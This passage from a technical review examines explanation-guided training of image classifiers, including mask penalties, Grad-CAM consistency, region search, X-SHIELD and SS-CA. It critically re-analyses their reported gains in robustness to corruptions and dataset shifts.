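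$$L = 0.8\,\big[\,2\,\mathrm{MSE}(R \odot \bar{S},\, 0) + 0.3\,\mathrm{MSE}(R \odot S,\, 1)\big] + 0.2\,L_{\text{conf}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. The first term lowers relevance in the background and the second raises it on the object. The second has a small weight because equal relevance everywhere on the object would stop the network from concentrating on its distinctive parts. $L_{\text{conf}}$ is the cross-entropy with the network's own prediction as the label, so the method needs no class labels.

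For DeiT-S, a small transformer, accuracy over three seeds rose from 8.3% to 10.4% on ImageNet-A (standard deviation 0.3 points) and from 28.3% to 31.5% on ObjectNet (0.1 points). Each seed used different classes for fine-tuning, as in the ViT results described earlier. Clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points for DeiT-S but fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points for the other six transformers. Masks from an automatic object finder worked as well as masks made by people.

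The effects of the loss terms are harder to separate than the method's description suggests. For ViT-B, a larger transformer, ObjectNet accuracy rose from 35.1% to 42.2% in the main run. Without the background term it still reached 39.7%, well over half of the gain, and clean accuracy did not fall. No run used the confidence term alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra fine-tuning rather than the maps. Chefer and colleagues report that accuracy collapses when the explanation terms are used alone, but this comparison does not show a collapse. Without the confidence term, ViT-B lost only 2.5 points of clean accuracy and DeiT-B gained half a point.

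Their tests covered new photographs, drawings, unusual viewpoints, and objects that had been moved, rotated or resized, but not common corruptions or added noise.

### Why a small gradient can mislead

Heo and colleagues object that a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a training picture. Let u be the strength of a sticker in the picture, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and suppose that the class score depends on it as

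$$s(u) = 3u^2 - 2u^3$$

Suppose a classifier's score is 3u² − 2u³, where u is 0 for a picture without a sticker and 1 for a picture with one. The slope, 6u(1 − u), is zero at both values. If every training picture either has the sticker or lacks it, the gradient penalty is therefore zero, even though adding the sticker raises the score from 0 to 1. Heo and colleagues found much the same thing in a small network trained on two-dimensional points. The penalty stopped the decision boundary from depending on the irrelevant feature at each training point, but the boundary still curved between the points. Heavy smoothing of the whole model straightened it, though smoothing also limits the model's response to useful features.

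They propose to change the marked region and demand a correct answer anyway:

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big)$$

Here m is the mask and κ limits the change to each pixel. Finding the true maximum is too hard, so Heo and colleagues tried three substitutes. The first averages over random noise, which amounts to noise training confined to the mask. The second runs an adversarial attack inside the mask. The third, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value under any allowed change. These bounds are guaranteed to hold, but they widen from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers.

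These methods work less well when the marked region is large. Suppose D irrelevant features each predict the target exactly, and one relevant feature predicts it with noise of variance 1/K. Heo and colleagues show that linear regression with random noise added to the irrelevant features still gives them a combined weight of D/(D + K). With K = 10, their combined weight is 50% for ten irrelevant features and 99% for a thousand.

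In a harder version of Decoy MNIST, where the decoy fills half the picture, combining the two approaches raised accuracy on the worst digit to 95.8%, compared with 46.2% for the gradient penalty alone and 51.4% for attacks inside the mask alone. Gradient measurements suggest that the gradient penalty did poorly alone because it had made the network insensitive to nearly everything, as the rival hypothesis predicts. It had reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but the gradient on the digit was only about four times as large. With interval bounds, the decoy's gradient was 6.7 and the digit's was about twenty times that.

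Heo and colleagues also used the skin photographs. The table gives accuracies in per cent over three seeds.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 79.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 63.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 62.2 |
| Attacks inside the mask | 65.4 | 71.7 |
| Attacks and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 70.4 |

Every method here improves on ordinary training in worst-group accuracy, the measure papers on this problem usually report. But the gradient penalty and CDEP classified more benign lesions correctly at the expense of missing many more cancers. The average of the two columns fell from 67.8% to 65.2% with the gradient penalty and 67.2% with CDEP. Raising the threshold for calling a lesion malignant might have had much the same effect. Only the methods in the last two rows improved the average.

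### Penalising the gradient throughout the marked region

Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, answer the objection by keeping the gradient penalty but applying it at the worst point in the neighbourhood:

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \varepsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|$$

In the sticker example, the slope is zero at u = 0 and u = 1 but 1.5 at u = ½, so this penalty is no longer zero if ε is at least ½. If the gradient on the marked pixels never exceeds δ in the neighbourhood, changing those pixels by up to ε can move the score by at most δε.

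This maximum is also impractical to compute exactly, and the substitutes are similar: random samples (Rand-R4), an attack on the gradient (Adv-R4) and interval bounds (Cert-R4). As written, all three measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood, whereas the loss above uses the gradient's size. They would therefore not penalise a score that rose linearly with the sticker, because its gradient would be constant. Anyone reusing the method should check whether the code computes the gradient's change or its size.

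The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The plant pictures show healthy and diseased leaves against a misleading background.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 (1.7) | 51.7 (3.1) | 52.5 (10.0) |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 (5.9) | 63.0 (4.1) | 64.8 (20.6) |
| Heo's interval method with gradient penalty | 88.1 (1.9) | 70.9 (2.1) | 76.0 (5.1) |
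| Rand-R4 | 88.9 (1.4) | 78.2 (4.5) | 66.5 (29.2) |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 (1.2) | 66.7 (1.9) | 79.2 (5.7) |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 (0.4) | 71.5 (9.2) | 82.3 (1.1) |

Cert-R4 is clearly best on the digits and probably best on the plants. On the skin lesions it leads the older interval method by 0.6 points, but the standard deviation is 9.2, so this is no evidence of a difference. Rand-R4 does best on the skin lesions but is very erratic on the plants. All the guided methods beat ordinary training on average, though their ranking depends on the dataset.

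### Explanation-guided adversarial training

In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine a guide map with adversarial training. The method, EGAT, uses the loss

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{guide}} + L_{\text{mix}}$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual cross-entropy. Writing Φ for the Grad-CAM map, the other terms are:

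- $L_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + 0.2\,\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2$, which asks for the same prediction and the same map after an attack.
- $L_{\text{guide}}$, the binary cross-entropy between Φ(x) and a guide map M(x), which pulls the explanation towards the guide.
- $L_{\text{mix}}$, which blends two pictures of the same class. The network must label the blend correctly, and its map must match the blend of the two maps. A further penalty keeps maps small.

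The default guide map is a greyscale copy of the picture. Chen and colleagues reason that brightness and contrast often follow the outlines of objects, and the copy takes no effort to make. But it does not indicate where the object is, so for a picture of a black dog in the snow, it would direct the network to the snow.

The experiments used ResNet-50s trained on Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections with five shared classes. The main results come from held-out pictures from the same location or collection as the training pictures, so the Terra Incognita figures do not measure accuracy at new locations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four locations. The attack could change pixel values by up to 0.02, apparently on the 0-to-1 scale.

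| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 10.5 |
| EGAT | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| EGAT without $L_{\text{guide}}$ | 83.6 | 52.3 |
| EGAT without $L_{\text{adv}}$ | 86.1 | 21.5 |

The guide map did not improve accuracy under attack. On VLCS, average accuracy under attack was also slightly higher without the map (64.0%) than with it (62.8%), compared with 15.7% for ordinary training. Training with the explanation-based terms and blending gave the best clean accuracy on Terra Incognita, but the 1.7-point gain is hard to judge without error bars.

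To test shifts between collections, Chen and colleagues trained on one part of VLCS and tested on another, in all twelve combinations. Average accuracy was 65.9% for EGAT, 63.6% for a plain input-gradient penalty and 61.5% for ordinary training. They emphasise that EGAT had the best average rank among six methods, but the figures for two of the other methods look wrong. For three pairs of collections, each of these two has identical accuracy when the training and test collections are swapped. One of them, for example, scores 34.75% in both directions between Caltech101 and SUN09, while the two directions differ by more than 25 points for every method except these two.

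Better guides seem to improve accuracy. In networks apparently trained on Caltech101, human-drawn guide maps raised accuracy from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007 and from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09. (The table's caption lists VOC2007 as the training set, but its figures match those for Caltech101.) This is better evidence that outside explanations help than any of the results from the greyscale copies.

### Markers, backgrounds and damage to the whole picture

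Masks work best against a misleading marker, because only the marker's pixels change between training and use, so a network that ignores them gives the same answer as before. The same holds for a swapped background if the mask covers it and the network has learned to recognise the object.

Noise changes the object as well. Under weak Gaussian noise, the variance of a class score splits into two parts:

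$$\sigma^2\big(\|g_{\text{marked}}\|^2 + \|g_{\text{object}}\|^2\big)$$

where the two g's are the parts of the gradient on the marked pixels and on the object. A perfect mask penalty removes the first part and leaves the second. Suppose the marked pixels account for 40% of the total. Removing their share lowers the standard deviation of the score by 23%. But if the network now leans harder on the object, and the gradient there grows by 30%, the benefit is gone.

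Masked training also does nothing to favour features of the object that survive blur and fog, as the earlier cow example showed. When the object is hard to make out, as with a blurred shape in a green field, the background may even be the best evidence left, and masked training discourages the network from using it. Chefer and colleagues saw a similar problem on undamaged pictures. Pool tables were among the classes their method harmed most, because the network tended to name an object in the foreground instead.

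The papers on these methods do not establish whether they improve robustness to common corruptions. Heo and colleagues added noise to parts of images, but they did so to measure how much a network relied on each part. Chen and colleagues tested EGAT against adversarial attacks and on shifts between datasets, but not on common corruptions. If masks help against corruption at all, they most likely help when the damage falls mainly on the background, as with fog that thickens with distance. Comparing results on depth-independent fog and on the depth-based fog of the 3D corruptions would test this directly.

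### Costs and signs of failure

Drawing masks by hand is slow, and automatic rules introduce errors. Rieger and colleagues found the coloured patches by looking for regions that differed from typical Caucasian skin, a rule that could mark darker skin as irrelevant. When Ghitu and colleagues damaged masks on purpose, enlarging them did the most harm, because the penalty then also fell on the object, while shrinking them did little harm. When time is limited, a few tight masks are therefore a better choice than many loose ones. Cert-R4 kept its accuracy on Decoy MNIST with masks for only a fifth of the pictures.

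The methods vary widely in how much computation they need. For each picture, Rand-R4 needs one forward and backward pass per random sample, Adv-R4 needs two per attack step, and Cert-R4 needs two in total but does not scale to a ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues report that EGAT adds 16% to training time, presumably relative to another slow method, because the attack alone takes several passes. Tuning can also be laborious. When Chefer and colleagues applied Ross's penalty to transformers, they had to set its weight separately for each model, and the values differed by a factor of 100.

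Several signs suggest that a mask penalty has failed, even if the penalty itself is close to zero:

- Accuracy still changes when someone replaces the marked region with a plain colour or with the same region from another picture.
- The gradient on the object has shrunk about as much as the gradient on the marked pixels.
- One group improves while another gets worse, as with the benign and malignant lesions.
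- Results differ greatly between seeds, like the 29-point standard deviation of Rand-R4 on the plants.
- The network has moved to another shortcut that no mask covers, which Ghitu and colleagues name as a general weakness of this approach.

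## Training on the model's own explanations: smoothness, consistency and hidden features

Some methods need no masks because they use the classifier's own attribution maps. They penalise maps that are jagged or that don't move when the image is moved, or they use the maps to choose which parts of the image to hide during training. Researchers have tested several of these methods on noise and other common corruptions, so the evidence is more direct than for the mask methods. But in most of these experiments, something simpler than the use of attribution maps could account for the gain.

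### Smoothing the map

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, apply the idea that neighbouring pixels should have a similar effect on the prediction. They measure this effect with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients compare a picture with a blank one, usually black. Each pixel's score contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if it belongs to a black dog. Expected gradients replace the blank image with other training pictures x′ and average over them:

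$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here D is the training data and α is a random number between 0 and 1, so each term takes the gradient at a random blend of two pictures. An accurate map of one picture requires 100 to 200 blends, but one blend per picture is enough during training because the errors average out over many steps.

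The penalty is the total variation of the map, which adds up the jumps between neighbouring pixels:

$$\Omega = \sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}|$$

A network could lower this sum by shrinking every score, so Erion and colleagues first divide the map by its standard deviation. In a row of four pixels with scores 0, 4, 0 and 4, the jumps add up to 12 and the standard deviation is 2, so the penalty is 6. Halving all four scores leaves the penalty at 6, whereas rearranging them as 0, 0, 4 and 4 lowers it to 2. The network therefore can't lower the penalty simply by scaling down its sensitivity to every pixel. Its sensitivity may still fall, though, because the changes that smooth a map may also shrink the gradients.

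### The noise test and its price

Erion and colleagues trained five networks per method, each with different starting weights, and tested them on pictures with increasing levels of Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 they used VGG16, an older convolutional network. At high noise levels, the network with the penalty was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, and it also beat a network trained to smooth plain input gradients. But accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93% to 85%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 points.

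A loss of eight points is large compared with the 0.2 points of clean accuracy that Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost on ImageNet when trained with Gaussian noise. The smoothness experiment has no noise-trained network for comparison.

The loss of clean accuracy follows from how Erion and colleagues chose λ. They tried twenty values, each ten times the last, and took the one with the smoothest maps among those that kept test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. Using clean test accuracy to choose λ is only a mild leak, since accuracy under noise played no part in the choice. The coarse steps between values matter more. Both penalties ended up at λ = 0.001, and accuracy collapsed at the next value up. Because expected gradients and plain gradients have different units, the same λ can constrain one network much more than the other, which may explain some of the advantage of expected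 gradients over plain gradients.

With a limit of 1% instead of 10%, λ dropped to 0.0001 and clean accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary network. The gain under noise was small, as was the gain from smoothing plain gradients. Most of the headline result therefore depends on accepting the large loss of clean accuracy.

The results on handwritten digits are less clear. The main text reports that smoothing expected gradients gives better accuracy under noise than smoothing plain gradients, but the supplement describes the two as similar. Clean accuracy was 99.3% for the ordinary network, 98.9% with smoothed plain gradients and 98.4% with smoothed expected gradients. On ImageNet, fine-tuning a VGG16 with the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 70.9% to 69.9% after one epoch, and to 67.4% after another quarter of an epoch with λ doubled. The ImageNet experiment compared only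 maps and clean accuracy.

Expected gradients could plausibly do better than plain ones because they sample the space between pictures. Heo and colleagues objected that a plain gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a training picture. If sampling between pictures is what helps, a plain gradient-norm penalty at the same blends might work as well, without any smoothness requirement.

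Outside image classification, Erion and colleagues tested whether the content of a constraint matters. They trained models to predict how leukaemia samples respond to drugs and penalised differences between the attribution scores of related genes. The penalty improved predictions, but a version with randomly assigned gene relationships brought no significant gain across ten runs. The equivalent control for images would smooth the attribution map over randomly paired pixels instead of neighbouring ones.

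They also dispute the claim that CDEP, the contextual decomposition method, needs less computation than expected gradients. When both methods trained an entire VGG16 on the skin photographs, expected gradients ran faster and used less memory. CDEP's reported speed came from freezing the early layers and processing every picture through them in advance. CDEP still needs less computation if only the last layers need training and the penalty applies to a few groups of pixels.

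### Maps that move with the picture

If someone flips a photograph of a dog, the explanation map for "dog" should flip as well. Often it doesn't, and the map may highlight the dog in one version and the grass in the other.

GC, short for Grad-CAM consistency, was an early attempt to correct this. It feeds the network composites of several photographs, to make the map of an object depend less on its surroundings. Its successor, contrastive Grad-CAM consistency (CGC), comes from Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*. For each picture, the program does the following:

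1. It computes the Grad-CAM map for the top predicted class.
2. It crops, scales or flips that map at random.
3. It applies the same change to the picture and computes a new map for the same class.
4. It lowers the loss if the two maps match each other better than they match the maps of other pictures.

Write g for the Grad-CAM map and $T_i$ for the change applied to picture i. The loss for that picture is

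$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all pictures in the batch, and τ is 0.5. The other pictures block a shortcut. Without them, a network could match its maps by always highlighting the middle of the frame, or all of it. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of a map, so shrinking every score gains nothing.

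Pillai and colleagues report this loss for batches of 32. It would be 3.47 if all the maps were identical, and 1.65 if matching maps agreed perfectly and maps of different pictures did not overlap. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 3.15 on ImageNet and CGC reduced this to 2.64, so the maps were still a long way from following the pictures exactly.

CGC raised the share of the map inside the object's bounding box from 55% to 72%, while GC raised it to 59%. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6% with CGC and 74.4% with GC, and training with CGC took about 100 hours instead of 70. Pillai and colleagues found that accuracy improved mainly on datasets of similar-looking classes, especially with few labels. They aimed to improve explanations and did not test corrupted images.

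### Searching for the evidence

Jiao and colleagues doubt that matching Grad-CAM maps means much, because such a map may not reflect what drives the prediction. Their method shows the network parts of a picture and records how it responds:

1. The program divides the picture into 16 regions and starts with a black image.
2. It reveals one region at a time, choosing the region that most raises a score. The score is high when the visible regions yield the predicted class with confidence, and when the picture without them does not.
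3. It stops once the visible regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7.
4. It flips the picture, along with the ordered list of regions.
5. It penalises the network if a search on the flipped picture would not pick the same regions in the same order.

In symbols, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{r} \max\big(0,\ q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big) \;+\; \max\big(0,\ 0.7 - p_k + \delta\big)$$

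where $q_i(r)$ is the score after revealing region r at step i, $r_i^*$ is the region that should win, N is the number of comparisons, δ is a safety margin, and $p_k$ is the probability of the class once all k chosen regions are visible. Suppose δ is 0.05. If the right region scores 0.60 and a rival scores 0.62, that comparison adds 0.07 to the sum. If the rival scores 0.50, it adds nothing.

The program applies the penalty once every twenty training steps, and only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area. The penalty needs no second derivatives, which saves memory. On one A100 GPU, an epoch of ImageNet training for a ViT-B took 5.4 hours and used 39 gigabytes of memory with this penalty, compared with 5.4 hours and 64 gigabytes for CGC, and 2.6 hours and 34 gigabytes for the baseline without a penalty.

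The method may work because the last term of its penalty is close to ordinary training on partly hidden pictures, a simpler reason than the one Jiao and colleagues give. Under that term, the network must give the right answer a probability of at least 0.7 on a flipped picture with part of it blacked out. To find out whether the search matters, one would need to train with the same term but reveal random regions instead.

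### Seven methods on ImageNet-C

Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained ViT-B/16 for two epochs with each of seven explanation-based methods: GC, CGC, their own method, DRE, R2ET, CLIP-AFT and EGAT. DRE uses differences between data distributions as a signal for keeping explanations consistent, and R2ET trains for stable explanations. CLIP-AFT uses adversarial fine-tuning meant to make CLIP easier to interpret, and EGAT combines adversarial training with guide maps. Accuracies are in per cent, and a lower mCE is better.

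| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C, mCE | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no further training | 81.44 | 40.86 | 36.13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.15 | 42.03 | 36.55 |
| GC | 82.51 | 39.78 | 38.78 |
| CGC | 82.50 | 38.98 | 39.12 |
| Region search | 82.58 | 38.75 | 40.87 |
| DRE | 78.77 | 49.68 | 35.83 |
| R2ET | 77.18 | 47.05 | 32.17 |
| CLIP-AFT | 79.81 | 44.45 | 33.55 |
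| EGAT | 78.78 | 50.61 | 36.69 |

The region search has the best result in every column, but on ImageNet-C it leads CGC by only 0.23 points. The paper reports a 2.59% improvement there, but that is the relative reduction from GC's figure, and the reduction from CGC's is 0.59%. The paper gives one result per method, without error bars or any mention of seeds. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, repeated fine-tuning of one pretrained network gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.9 points on individual corruptions. An average over fifteen corruptions should vary less, but 0.23 points is still no basis for preferring the search to CGC. The lead of 1.75 points on ObjectNet looks more promising.

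The gap to plain fine-tuning is much larger, at 3.3 points. Some of it may come from a difference in learning rates. Jiao and colleagues started at 0.00005 for their own method and at 0.0002 for GC and CGC, and apparently for plain fine-tuning too. Plain fine-tuning also cut accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 35.4% to 29.3%, so the higher rate may have damaged useful features. Repeating plain fine-tuning at the lower rate would show how much of the gap comes from the learning rate.

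The comparison between CGC and plain fine-tuning is cleaner, since both seem to have used the higher rate. CGC still ended up 3.05 points lower on ImageNet-C. The table doesn't include a gradient-norm penalty, so we can't tell from it whether consistent maps or lower sensitivity caused the difference. Jiao and colleagues also rebuilt GC and CGC with Grad-ECLIP, a newer gradient-based map, so these figures are weak evidence about the original versions.

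The label "mCE" is doubtful as well. Another experiment in the paper reports the new method's accuracy as 60.2% on weather corruptions, 57.6% on blur, 65.9% on digital damage and 53.1% on noise. The average error over the fifteen corruptions is therefore about 40%, and dividing by AlexNet's errors would give an mCE of about 51. The figures in the table are therefore probably plain error rates. If so, accuracy drops from clean to corrupted images by 22.3 points for both the pretrained network and GC, 21.5 for CGC and 21.3 for the region search. All of GC's gain over the pretrained network on corrupted images, and about half of the region search's, would then come from higher clean accuracy.

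The same experiment compared the full penalty with a version that constrains only the final set of regions and ignores the order of the search. Constraining the order as well raised accuracy under noise from 45.5% to 53.1%, but by less than 0.4 points under weather, blur and digital corruption. Lower sensitivity would produce a gain almost entirely on noise, but noise is also where networks usually have the most room to improve.

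More stable explanations don't seem to explain the ranking. On the 100-class subset, the region search doubled the agreement between the maps of a picture and its mirror image, while GC left it unchanged at 0.14 and CGC lowered it to 0.13. Yet on ImageNet-C, CGC did almost as well as the region search. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different training sets and the agreement score relies on the same kind of search that the new method trains on. It still suggests that a large difference in explanation stability can accompany a very small difference in robustness to corruption.

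DRE, R2ET, CLIP-AFT and EGAT all made the network worse, lowering clean accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points and raising error on ImageNet-C by 3.6 to 9.8 points. Two of them involve adversarial training, which often has this effect. Poor tuning may also be a cause, since the comparison gives only one setting for each method. R2ET is the most informative case because it is designed specifically to make explanations stable.

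Jiao and colleagues also tried the region search on two convolutional networks, but only with rotated, cropped, warped and rescaled pictures. Average accuracy on these rose by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a ConvNeXt-B, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points respectively.

### Hiding the least important squares

A map can also guide training without any condition on the map itself. Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2025), in *X-SHIELD*, divide each picture into 64 squares and use the input gradient to rank them by importance. The program paints over the least important ones with the picture's average colour, which gives x′, and penalises any change in the prediction:

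$$R = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

This resembles AugMix's consistency penalty, but uses hidden squares instead of altered copies. The paper confusingly uses λ for the percentage of squares to hide, so λ = 3 means hiding one or two squares.

X-SHIELD had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training in 13 of 14 comparisons across seven datasets and two network sizes. Part of this lead may come from picking the luckiest run, because on every dataset except ImageNet, X-SHIELD's figure is the best result from about eight percentage settings, while ordinary training had one setting.

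Sevillano-García and colleagues included the right control, a version called R-SHIELD that hides random squares and had the same choice of percentages. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.92 points with X-SHIELD and 0.81 with R-SHIELD over the twelve comparisons without ImageNet. X-SHIELD was ahead in eight of the twelve according to their table (seven according to their text), and they found no significant difference in a statistical test. On ImageNet the two versions were within 0.04 points of each other. Nearly all of the accuracy gain therefore came from hiding part of the image, and using the explanation to choose which part added little or nothing.

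X-SHIELD's ranking of squares may be unreliable. On CIFAR-10 the penalty peaked at about 0.4 with X-SHIELD and 0.3 with random hiding, so hiding the supposedly unimportant squares apparently changed the predictions more than hiding random ones. The input gradient may be a poor guide to which squares matter for the predictions, since it measures the effect of a slight change rather than of hiding a whole square.

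The explanations did improve on some measures. Sevillano-García and colleagues report more "robust" explanations with X-SHIELD than with random hiding, meaning that repeated runs of a randomised explanation program agree better on the same picture. They tested only clean accuracy and explanation quality, not robustness to corruption. A press release for the journal version, TranSpread's *From opaque to accountable* (2026), reports about 31% extra training time and mentions no corruption test either.

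### Hiding the evidence the network relies on

Subset-selected counterfactual augmentation (SS-CA) takes the opposite approach and obscures the image regions that matter most to the model's prediction. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises a swan only by its head. Training on images with the head obscured should teach the network to use the neck and wings too.

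For each picture, the program picks a rival class from among the network's top guesses, such as "coot" for a picture of a goose. It then searches for regions whose removal pushes the prediction towards the rival, and fills them with a mixture of the picture's low frequencies, a blurred copy and the average colour. It keeps the altered picture $\tilde{x}$ only if the correct class has lost some of its lead but still wins. The training loss is

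$$L = L_{\text{task}}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{task}}(f(\tilde{x}), y)$$

with λ = 0.03 in the best run. SS-CA took 1.54 times as long as ordinary training and 1.37 times the memory.

The corruption test used a CLIP ViT-B/32 on 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracies are percentages, and the last two columns give the drop from clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Test pictures | Ordinary | SS-CA | Drop, ordinary | Drop, SS-CA |
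|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.5 | 92.7 | | |
| Gaussian noise | 72.8 | 76.7 | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 87.9 | 90.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Brightness | 83.9 | 87.2 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Contrast | 84.8 | 87.3 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

SS-CA raised accuracy by 3.2 points on clean pictures and by an average of 3.0 points across the four corruptions. The classifier therefore made fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures, but it lost about as much accuracy to corruption as before. The paper presents the four-point gain under Gaussian noise as a gain in robustness, but clean accuracy rose almost as much, so the drop under noise barely changed. The drop under blur and low contrast grew.

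The ordinary classifier may also have been a weak baseline. In this test CLIP's encoder stayed frozen and training changed only a linear final layer, so both methods used the same features for a noisy picture. With the same setup on the full ImageNet, SS-CA raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 31.6% to 49.7%. An 18-point gain from retraining one linear layer suggests that the ordinary layer had not finished learning, and the learning rate was very low (0.000001). Chen and colleagues average their results over "multiple runs" but don't report the number of runs or any error bars.

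Their ablation suggests that the mixed filling mattered more than the explanation. On ImageNet-R, switching to that filling, which could be applied to any region, accounted for 14.9 of those 18 points. Choosing the regions by the new search accounted for the other 3.1. No run combined the mixed filling with random regions, although a comparison with random regions had shown that X-SHIELD's explanations were nearly superfluous.

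### Suppressing pixels that LIME flags

LIME explains a prediction by hiding random parts of a picture many times and fitting a linear model to the network's responses. The coefficient $\beta_j$ of part j is its importance. Nayyem, Rakin and Wang (2024), in *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement*, use it to look for features that a network should not rely on. They flag a feature if it meets any of these conditions:

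- its importance is high although it is irrelevant to the task
- the input gradient there is large
- its importance varies a lot when the picture changes slightly

They then retrain the network with the flagged features set to zero, a penalty on the squared gradient for those features, and adversarial training using a one-step attack. They repeat the cycle until the network is robust enough. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use the same procedure, with a well-trained ResNet-50 as a reference for which features are relevant.

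Both papers report better results on CIFAR-10-C, but LIME may contribute little to the improvement. Any feature with a large enough gradient is flagged, whatever its LIME score, so the penalty is partly an ordinary gradient penalty on the largest gradients. Adversarial training affects accuracy on corrupted images by itself, and hiding parts of images can too. A fair baseline would keep the gradient penalty, adversarial training and hiding at the same strength, but flag the same number of features at random.

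Nayyem and colleagues also describe running LIME on the test images and collecting the features it flags into a single set for retraining. If they ran the experiments that way, information from the test set entered training. Wang and colleagues compute the explanations on training data instead. Their formula for the smallest change that can alter a prediction leaves out the gradients on flagged features. An attacker can still change those features, so the formula overstates the protection unless these gradients are exactly zero, and training only makes them small.

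## Testing whether the explanation itself does the work

A network trained with an explanation penalty may do better on corrupted images because it uses better evidence, or because it reacts less to every pixel. The published experiments that try to separate these effects mostly concern adversarial attacks, X-rays from different hospitals and visual question answering, rather than noise or blur.

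### How an explanation penalty can shrink the gradient

Let g be the gradient that a masked penalty uses, and let $m_i$ be 1 on pixels marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is then a weighted gradient norm:

$$\sum_i m_i\, g_i^2 \;\le\; \|g\|^2$$

Halving every $g_i$ cuts the penalty by three quarters and leaves the pattern of the map exactly as it was.

Smoothness penalties have the same loophole. No jump between neighbouring pixels exceeds the sum of their two absolute values, and each pixel has at most four neighbours, so the total variation of a gradient map obeys

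$$\mathrm{TV}(g) \;\le\; 4\sum_i |g_i|$$

Shrinking the gradient therefore satisfies this penalty, unless the program first rescales the map, as in Erion and colleagues' version.

Cosine penalties ignore the size of the map too, but this removes only the direct reward for shrinking it.

Expected gradients have a different safeguard, called completeness. The scores in the map must add up to the difference between the prediction for this picture and the average prediction for the reference pictures:

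$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}[f(x')]$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, against an average of 0.10 over the reference images, completeness requires the expected-gradients scores to add up to 0.85, so they can't all go to zero. They can still spread out, which reduces the Euclidean length of the attribution map. The length is 0.085 if the scores are spread evenly over 100 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 pixel values, and 0.015 if they are spread evenly over all of them. In a linear model whose input differs from the average reference by the same amount everywhere, the gradient shrinks by the same factor of 5.5, and so does the effect of Gaussian noise. A smoothness penalty on expected gradients could therefore lower sensitivity, even though completeness and normalisation both prevent it from doing so by simply shrinking all the scores to zero.

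*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) shows that penalising changes in integrated gradients can amount to robust training. If the map explains the loss L, and the penalty is the sum of the scores along the path from a picture x to the worst nearby picture x′, then by completeness the penalty equals L(x′) − L(x). Adding it to L(x) gives L(x′), which is what adversarial training minimises. Estimating the sum from the gradient at x alone gives a penalty on the size of the input gradient. These special cases add nothing to robust training, though other choices of penalty do constrain the map further.

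### Why a cleaner map is weak evidence

Lower sensitivity can by itself make the maps look better, so better-looking maps after training are not enough to show that the maps explain the gain. Researchers often make this inference anyway. Martnishn and Anderson do so for their layer-wise derivative penalty, although they describe the maps as qualitative evidence.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, show why with a two-class linear classifier. Its score is the inner product of the picture x with a fixed vector z, and the distance from the picture to the decision boundary is

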